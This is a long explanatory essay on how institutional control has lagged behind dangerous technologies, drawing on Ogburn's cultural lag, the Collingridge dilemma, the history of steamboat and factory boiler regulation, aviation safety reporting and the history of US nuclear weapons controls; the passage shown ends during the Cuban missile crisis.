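# When destructive capability outpaces institutional judgment: how the gap has closed, or not, and whether AI tools can help

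## What the gap is and how to tell whether it is closing

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came eighteen years later, in 1963. Sociologists, lawyers and historians of technology have studied delays of this kind for about a century. They share a worry that people gain the power to do great harm before their institutions can govern it.

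Capability here means what a technology lets people do, mainly the harm it makes possible. Judgment means an institution's ability to foresee harm, agree on a response, commit to it and carry it out. The institution may be a legislature, a regulator, an army or an alliance of states. The gap is the period when people can use a capability but no working control limits its harms. A law that nobody enforces leaves the gap open, and a control that lapses reopens it. A technical lock or a settled habit of restraint can close it without any law.

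### Why the gap arises

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the oldest of the standard explanations, cultural lag, in 1922. He distinguished material culture (tools, factories, houses) from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. Usually the material side changes first, and the old customs persist for years in conditions they no longer fit.

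Ogburn's main test was the treatment of industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove the employer's negligence, which suited farms and small workshops but worked badly in factories and on railways. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn judged that the country needed a new system by some point between 1850 and 1870, but it got one around 1915, by which time most industrial states had laws that paid injured workers almost automatically. No accident statistics existed for the early years, so he estimated deaths by applying a later rate, about one per thousand workers a year, to the 3.5 million men in industry, transport and trade in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths for the year, and the same method gave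 about 300,000 for the forty years to 1910.

Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay. Ogburn attributed the delay to legislatures that met only every two years, attachment to old customs, and a conflict of interest between the class that needed the law and the society as a whole, which had to pass it.

Ogburn expected institutions to catch up in time, but the British historian of science David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting made the task harder. Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about the harm it does, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, firms, workers and users have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend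 it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the two halves of the dilemma, knowledge and control, as separate conditions. It cites fisheries research showing that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and overfishing follows even where laws exist to prevent it. Interests can therefore distort an institution's beliefs about a risk long before they obstruct its response.

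Collingridge proposed ways to keep some control despite the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they study his remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. These measures make errors easier to correct without requiring anyone to predict a particular harm.

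Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described a "pacing problem" in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). His chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Allenby and Herkert, identifies two causes. First, statutes often assume that conditions will not change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied a series of increasingly strict requirements for states with polluted air to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Second, the institutions themselves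 have slowed down. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and legislatures often take up a subject only when a crisis forces them to, then may leave it alone for decades.

The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Better forecasts would ease the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, but they would have done little for American factory workers, whose injuries were plain to see, or for a legislature with no room on its calendar. Faster procedures would help with Marchant's problem, but if Collingridge was right that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, rules made quickly may be wrong.

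*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI can go from a toy to a major technology in the several years that Congress may need to pass a law. Amodei grants that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also describes being caught in the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take, and a law written then might have imposed useless duties while missing the main risks. The company therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory testing, with a power to block the release of unsafe models, and he feared that policy was already at least a year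 behind. He has a commercial stake in such rules, but his account of the early years closely fits the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to predict while it is new.

### Four parts of judgment and four dates

An institution can fail at foresight, agreement, commitment or execution, the four parts of the definition of judgment, and each kind of failure needs different help. Foresight means knowing that a harm is coming, and roughly how. Agreement means getting people with different interests to settle on a response. Commitment means making that response binding, so that it survives a change of government, a lawsuit or a temptation to cheat. Execution is the daily work of inspecting, paying, repairing and punishing.

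American accident compensation had trouble with the last three. The foreign model was available from 1884, yet most states took about thirty years to agree on a law. Courts struck down early attempts in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional, which was a failure of commitment. Ogburn thought that even after the laws spread, in most cases they covered perhaps three-quarters of employees at best.

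Foresight and agreement are easy to confuse because people who disagree about a policy often disagree about the future as well. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human existence, optimists and pessimists rarely differed over present facts, but they did differ over forecasts and over what causes what. Definitions and values played a larger part when the subject was AI companionship. Better forecasts could in principle settle disputes about the future, while disputes about definitions and values need bargaining. But disputes about forecasts can persist despite evidence and goodwill. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months of structured discussion, with little convergence.

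Technologies can be compared using four dates: the year the capability first became usable, and the years of the first credible warning, the first binding rule, and the first evidence that the rule worked.

| Date | Industrial accidents in the United States |
|---|---|
| Capability first usable | Between 1850 and 1870, when industry grew large enough to injure workers in great numbers |
| First credible warning | By 1880 at the latest, when Britain passed the liability law that Alabama later copied |
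| First binding rule | 1885, when Alabama weakened one of the employers' legal defences |
| First evidence that a rule worked | About 1917, when figures from iron and steel plants showed accidents about 50% less frequent than in 1912 |

If a warning came before the capability was usable, the institution did not lack foresight. A long wait between the warning and a rule suggests trouble agreeing or committing. If a long time then passes before there is evidence that the rule worked, the cause may be poor execution, a weak rule, or just a lack of measurement. Alabama's liability law and its successors were weak. In the first decade of the twentieth century, after New York had passed its own law, insurers there reported paying in only one injury case out of eight. Dating the closing of the gap from the first statute would place it about thirty years too early.

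The last date is the most open to dispute. Accident rates in the steel plants were already falling between 1907 and 1912, before most states had compensation laws, and employers had their own reasons to stop losing skilled men. The laws probably helped, but the figures alone don't show how much.

### Inference from a record without catastrophe

The fourth date is even harder to determine for a disaster that has never happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, 81 years ago as of August 2026, but this does not by itself show that the controls work.

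If nuclear war has the same chance p of breaking out every year, independently of previous years, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%. The record is therefore compatible, at the conventional 95% level, with any yearly chance from zero up to about 3.6%. At the top of that range, the chance of a nuclear war within the next 25 years would be about 60%. At 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% by this method would require a total of about 300 years without nuclear war.

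The assumption of a constant chance is surely false, and dropping it makes it even harder to tell whether the gap is closing. If the chance of war were 5% a year for the first 20 years and 0.5% a year for the next 61, the chance of no war in the whole period would be about 26%. It would be the same if the 61 safer years came first and the 20 more dangerous years came last, so we can't tell from the absence of war alone whether control is improving or decaying.

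The years without nuclear war are still some evidence that the risk is low. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who takes up juggling chainsaws while climbing without a rope, survives a few months and declares the hobby safe. Those months are some evidence of safety, but they don't outweigh the strong reasons to think the hobby is deadly. Dynomight argues that 62 uneventful years should likewise modestly lower an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. For example, suppose someone starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, for an average estimate of 2%. After 81 years without nuclear war, the odds favour the lower value by about five to one and the average falls to about 1.3%, though that result still depends mostly on the two values chosen at the start.

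A further problem is survivorship bias, since nobody is left to record the worst outcomes. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a simple model of the effect. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company.) Let P be the true chance that a catastrophe strikes in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Among the histories that humanity survives, the share that contain a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, that share is one in eleven, so survivors who estimated the danger from their own past would put it at about 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

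Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. For nuclear war, the size of the effect depends on how likely the war is to kill everyone. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving, the factor in the same model would be only about 1.06. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that estimates from the historical record do not suffer from this bias, even for total extinction. The long survival of life is evidence that events able to end it are rare, and Thomas holds that this evidence and the shadow cancel out, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one. Even if Thomas is right, 81 years is a short record, and the 3.6% limit still holds.

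Smaller failures are more informative than the absence of large ones. Airliners and power reactors often have minor failures, which their operators track closely, so engineers can check whether safeguards work without waiting for a disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* relies on such experience in judging both industries well managed, but warns that a low death toll does not by itself prove that rare and severe dangers are well managed. For nuclear weapons, the comparable evidence is near misses, events that could have become catastrophes. These are hard to interpret because each one shows both that the danger was real and that something stopped it. The number of known near misses also depends on how much governments disclose.

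### Doubts about the claim

People often complain that power is outrunning wisdom, but wisdom has no unit of measurement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that *cultural lag* was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, but that critics attacked it as subjective. Ogburn himself conceded that whether an institution has become less suited to its conditions is often a matter of opinion, and that a proposal for reform does not prove that a lag exists. Even in his best case, he had to decide how many injuries were too many. The four dates also require judgment, since people can dispute which warning was credible or which rule was binding, but they let readers see the disputed choice and try another.

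The extreme claim that societies cannot control new technologies is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites forty years of environmental and safety regulation as evidence against it. Control came more easily when a new product did harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, or when a poorly understood danger was confined to a few sites in competent hands, as with reactors. It was harder when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, when the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when the field was loosely defined, as the article says of artificial intelligence. These cases weaken the pacing account, because a new mechanism of harm predicted delay better than a new technology did. Much of the success, though, came from cleaning up after the damage had begun. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators dealt with their exhaust.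 Acting that late is tolerable only when the damage is gradual and reversible, unlike the damage from a nuclear war.

Institutions can also do harm by being too cautious. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon had evidence that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every food contained traces of some possible carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts repeatedly rejected the exemptions, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996. Marchant counts this as a failure of law to keep up with science, though here keeping up would have made the law less strict.

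## Learning from accidents: the steam boiler

Many safety rules developed in the same sequence. An accident hurts people, someone investigates, experts settle on a cause, a public or trade body writes a standard, someone with power enforces it, and accidents become rarer. This happened twice with American steam boilers, on steamboats before the Civil War and in factories after it.

### Explosions on the rivers

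Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel the next year. The panel recommended testing boilers under pressure and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice, but both measures became federal law 35 years later.

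Explosions killed well over 2,000 people in the meantime. A steamboat captain counted 2,563 deaths in 233 explosions between 1818 and 1848, a figure Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, considers slightly too high. A modern recount gives 2,221. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but a boat on the lower Mississippi could pass through ten states, and no state could enforce its rules on the boat. Only Congress could regulate the whole river system, and it took up the subject when a spectacular disaster forced it to. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, Congress considered a bill, but it died in the House. The Treasury paid for research after an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830.

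The money went to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts. Historians regard it as the first federal grant for scientific research. Boatmen and engineers had many theories about why boilers burst. Some thought water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought cold water flashed into high-pressure steam when it met overheated metal, or that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The Institute's team built a small glass boiler to watch the water and a larger iron one to take measurements, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. It found no hydrogen explosions. It also found that adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and that a slow build-up of steam could be as destructive as a quick one. A second group measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

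The reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838, but the House resisted until April, when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The resulting Steamboat Act was the first federal safety regulation, and it was weak. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the five dollars a boat's owner paid for each boiler inspection. The Act gave inspectors no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. It made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued because many owners could not pay damages. The Waterways Journal counts at least 70 marine explosions and more than 600 deaths from 1841 to 1848, and nine manslaughter convictions in ten years.

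In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a second Act, which took effect the following January. Inspectors now had to test every passenger steamer's boilers once a year by filling them with water and pumping the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A boiler that fails this test usually leaks or splits without exploding, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam does. The Act limited a new boiler of standard size and thickness to 110 pounds per square inch and let inspectors put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. It also changed who paid the inspectors, who now received fixed salaries (Short 1922, *Steamboat-Inspection Service*). Nine supervising inspectors appointed by the President could report careless inspectors for dismissal, and local boards licensed pilots and engineers.

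### How much the rules achieved

Langlois and colleagues compiled yearly rates for the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. The table averages these rates by period. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Period | Latest federal step | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | None | 54 | 390 |
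| 1831–1838 | Franklin Institute research | 20 | 210 |
| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell nearly sixfold before the second Act and about fourfold after it. Much of the early improvement came from craftsmen who gradually changed boilers and engines. Boats, for example, tended to explode at or near the dock. The main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boiler, so they stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level dropped, and the exposed metal overheated. In the years before 1852, owners adopted a separately driven "doctor pump" that kept working at the dock. Glass water gauges were introduced at about the same time, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in the ends of boilers.

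To separate the laws' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for time, the age of the fleet and the crowding of boats. The Act of 1838 had no detectable effect, but their estimate implies that the Act of 1852 cut the explosion rate by about 65%, with a 95% range from roughly a third to four-fifths. The effect disappeared when they dated the law to 1848 or 1850 instead, which makes it less likely that they had only picked up the older trend. They also projected the earlier pattern forward. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853, but only 42% below it by 1860. If the projection is right, the Act brought forward an improvement that was already under way and prevented about 80 explosions in eight years.

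Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but this is hard to reconcile with how few people read the research. The government printed 500 copies of the Institute's report, and river engineers hardly knew of it until the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849. By then the explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths. Wider knowledge of the research may have helped after 1849, while the new pumps and gauges were spreading, so some of the improvement credited to the Act of 1852 could be due to the research and the equipment.

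Short runs of good luck misled people at the time. A man who had promoted the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months. The rates and traffic figures in Langlois and colleagues imply about 10 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1853, but about 114 in 1854. A series that ends in 1860 also leaves out the worst explosion, which happened on the *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865. Three of its four boilers exploded with more than 2,200 people on board, and over 1,500 died, more than twice the number killed by explosions on those rivers in the law's first eight years.

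Enforcement had limits too. Bernhardt reports that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170 pounds per square inch, because crews usually ran at 175 to 200. Crews wanted a reserve of power, since a boat that lost headway in a swift current could hit rocks or another vessel. For the same reason, engineers hated the Evans safety guard, a device with an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855, although it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use on the rivers.

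On the four dates used to compare technologies, the river steamboat scores 1807, 1817, 1838 and 1853.

### Insurers and engineers on land

The Act of 1852 covered passenger vessels but not factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, offered factory owners private inspection and insurance. An insurer that must pay for an explosion has a reason to look for cracks and corrosion first, and it can refuse to cover a boiler that its inspector considers unsafe. Unlike the river inspectors of 1838, Hartford's inspectors worked for the company that would pay for an explosion. The company also kept national records. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives the company's figures for 1880 as 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had the most.

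Recorded explosions then increased. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, lists 198 for 1887 and warns that many others went unrecorded, and Hartford's records show 365 for 1897. Industry was adding boilers quickly and running them at higher pressure. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, about 100,000 were in service by 1890, and the typical pressure had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80. At around 200 recorded explosions a year, roughly one boiler in 500 blew up annually. These totals include both insured and uninsured boilers, so they can't show whether Hartford's inspections worked. But they do show that the national toll did not fall while insurance was voluntary and owners who skimped on maintenance could skimp on insurance too.

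Some defects also escaped careful inspectors. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual 90 pounds and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room at most five minutes. The case that changed the rules was a boiler explosion that destroyed the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905. Of about 200 people in the part of the building that collapsed, 58 died and 117 were injured. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891. Its inspector had passed the boiler on 28 December, and the factory had not used it again until the day before the explosion.

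*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), in Hartford's magazine The Locomotive, blamed a "lap-joint crack". The builder had made the shell by overlapping the edges of iron or steel plates and riveting them. Cracks in such a joint start on the hidden face where the plates touch, and may run a long way before they reach a visible surface. Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors and three from insurance companies also told the inquest that it was. The district attorney concluded that the moral blame lay with whoever had devised that type of boiler.

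Once the investigators blamed the design, better inspection was no longer enough. Massachusetts endorsed rules on pressures, plugs and rivets, and in 1911 ASME set up a committee to write a code for the whole country. Its first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to the limits on pressure, railway managers wanted different inspection requirements, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia boiler engineer, accused ASME of propaganda for state control. The code needed no new scientific discovery. Butted plates, which are joined edge to edge instead of overlapping, were introduced before 1900, according to a timeline by the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Hartford had written its own standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. When states and cities made the ASME code law, they added the power to keep a bad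 boiler out of service.

Boiler injuries have fallen greatly over the long run. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, most of them minor, with one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries. The United States alone had 555 in 1880. The code was only part of the reason. Steel had also replaced wrought iron, welding had replaced most riveting, automatic controls had replaced firemen, and factories had switched from steam engines to electric motors. The effects of the code and of better metallurgy are hard to separate, because the code was one of the ways better materials and joints became compulsory. Low water, operator error and poor maintenance were still the leading causes of incidents in 1996.

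### Commercial aviation

Aviation has taken the same mechanism further. The international standard for investigating air accidents defines the purpose as preventing future accidents, not assigning blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates but does not regulate, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration as freely as it criticises an airline. Its formal conclusions are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to withhold information.

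A crash in 1974 showed why investigators also needed reports from flights that landed safely. TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the government opened a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots would not confess errors to the agency that could take their licences. NASA removes the names, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty.

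In *Airline Safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. Jet engines, radar and cockpit warnings of approaching terrain account for part of the improvement, much as better pumps did for steamboats.

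### What this kind of learning needs

Boilers and airliners share four features: their failures have been frequent, local, survivable for society, and attributable to a cause.

When accidents are frequent, it is easier to tell whether a safety rule works or people have just been lucky. If a technology normally has ten independent accidents a year, a total of ten or fewer over two years would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the effect of a rule that halves the rate soon shows up in the count. If it normally has one accident in twenty years, it must go sixty years without an accident before the probability of such a run by chance falls to even 5%. The Space Shuttle's safety record was similarly hard to interpret. Before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The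 shuttle had by then flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that happening even if the risk was 1 in 100.

The damage from a boiler explosion was confined to a boat or a factory, and the rest of the country could study the wreckage. In 1977, by contrast, an influenza virus closely resembling strains from around 1950 spread across the world. Many virologists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which. Without an agreed source, there was no particular practice to forbid.

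Attribution also fails when harm comes slowly. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, when a worker may have long since left the factory. Britain introduced its first dust rules for the asbestos industry in 1931 and banned asbestos fully in 1999. The harm must also be survivable. A nuclear war might destroy the institutions that would have to draw the lessons, and even if they survived, the lessons would come too late for most of the people they were meant to protect.

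### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses seem to offer a way round these limits, since they are far more common than disasters and their witnesses survive. The National Board favours a similar approach for boilers, counting the violations that inspectors find as an early warning. But people often take a near miss as good news.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), with participants who included NASA staff. Participants judged a manager whose spacecraft had escaped failure only by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In another task, they decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone was given the same odds of damage, but those who knew that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed took the risk more often. NASA itself behaved in much the same way. Insulating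 foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and the agency kept flying even after a piece struck one of *Atlantis*'s booster rockets in October 2002. In January 2003 foam hit *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

This evidence comes from experiments and a single organisation, but airline records support it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents with no clear sign of serious danger, even though aviation had spent decades building systems to collect such reports. People therefore learn most readily from near misses that resemble an accident they already fear, so where no such accident has happened yet, near misses are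 a poor substitute for one.

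## Locks, procedures and false alarms: keeping nuclear weapons under control

No nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, so the people who tried to make them safer had to learn from near misses and imagined accidents. They were also adding controls to weapons the armed forces had already deployed in large numbers. American planners call the problem "always/never": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. The two requirements conflict because a device that blocks an unauthorised explosion might also block an authorised one.

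The first atomic bombs were easier to control because crews kept the nuclear core separate from the rest of the bomb until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core permanently inside. They needed less preparation, but anyone who seized one had a complete bomb, and a crash or fire could now involve one.

### Coded locks

Fred Iklé was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He wrote an early warning about accidental and unauthorised detonation, which The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* dates to October 1958. He suggested coded locks and a rule that nobody should be able to arm a weapon alone.

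Congress pressed for such a lock. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. The allies owned the aircraft and missiles, while American soldiers kept custody of the warheads. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected the bases late that year. One of its advisers, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, later recalled allied fighter-bombers standing ready with American bombs on board, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The committee recommended electronic devices to strengthen American custody and command.

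President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, quotes officials' fears of "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether the weapons were for American or allied forces.

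The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch in the weapon or its launcher that prevents the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code and releases it only with an order to use the weapon. The lock can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but not a president who gives the order because of a false alarm.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their headquarters before the codes went out. The engineers had first called the device a "prescribed action link" and changed "prescribed" to "permissive" partly to make it sound less restrictive. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became cautious when the administration asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. It still supported the locks, but did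 not want them in every weapon system until the forces had some experience using them.

The US military took decades to adopt the locks. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility study was ready. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no lock, and the services took about two more years to finish fitting locks to them. The navy held out longest, and until the 1990s the officers of an American missile submarine could physically launch its missiles without a code from shore.

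The military may also have undermined some of the locks it did have. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Unauthorised use of the nuclear weapons in Europe became possible in the late 1950s. The first credible warning came in 1958 and the first binding rule in 1962. The fourth date is missing because there is no public record of anyone trying to fire a locked weapon without permission, and nobody can say whether the locks have ever prevented anything.

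### The two-person rule and safer designs

The two-person rule, which needed no new technology, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. Each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers had to turn separate keys at the same moment, and the keyholes were too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre normally had to send its own command as well. The rule fails if the two people conspire. It also does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine, but nobody else has to approve it.

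Locks and procedures could not stop a bomb from exploding in a crash, so engineers changed the bombs. Conventional explosives around the core must go off in a precise pattern to produce a full nuclear explosion. In a "one-point safe" design, explosives that ignite at a single point, as they might in a fire, produce almost no nuclear energy. A standard set in 1968 limited the chance of failure to one in a million. In the 1970s Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed a "strong link" that keeps power from the detonators until it receives a signal too distinctive for a short circuit to produce. Sandia paired this with a "weak link", which fails early in a fire and disables the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link.

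Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s pressing the armed services to refit older weapons, but the services often preferred to wait for new ones. In 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half the stockpile had the modern electrical protection. In a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022), William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

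### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive (2014), citing a declassified Sandia study, reports that the force of the break-up started both bombs' arming mechanisms, even though the crew had left them in the "safe" position. One bomb opened its parachute and went through most of the steps of a real attack. It didn't explode when it hit the ground because a switch that the crew would have turned from the cockpit was still at "safe". The other bomb fell freely into a field. The impact moved its switch to "arm" but also wrecked parts it needed to explode.

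Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, adds that this kind of switch was prone to error and puts the bomb's yield at two to four megatons. A more reassuring view is that the switch was there to stop such an explosion and did so. Some people argue that a crash could hardly have set off all the explosives at exactly the right moment. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Final switch Goldsboro 1961*, calls this irrelevant because the danger was that the bomb's own firing system would set them off, as it would after a deliberate drop.

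The failure of three devices in one accident also weakens the usual argument for having several. If each of four safeguards failed independently in one crash out of ten, three or more would fail together in only about one crash in 270. But the failures at Goldsboro had a common cause, because a bomb tearing loose from a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same forces as one dropped on purpose.

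The Air Force kept flying armed bombers so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. It stopped only after two more crashes, one on the Spanish coast in January 1966 and one in Greenland in January 1968. In both, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. This is fairly good evidence that one-point safety worked.

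### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For thirteen days Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to avoid a war while their forces were on high alert, and several of the most dangerous events happened without either leader's knowledge.

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with the crew, helped talk him out of it. Historians accept that B-59 carried the torpedo but disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order. Other Soviet submariners have doubted Orlov's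 account, and witnesses differ on whether the most dangerous moment came underwater or after the submarine surfaced.

The same day, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The U-2 pilot made it out of Soviet airspace before the two sides met. Two days earlier, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, had mistaken a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a wiring fault set off the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

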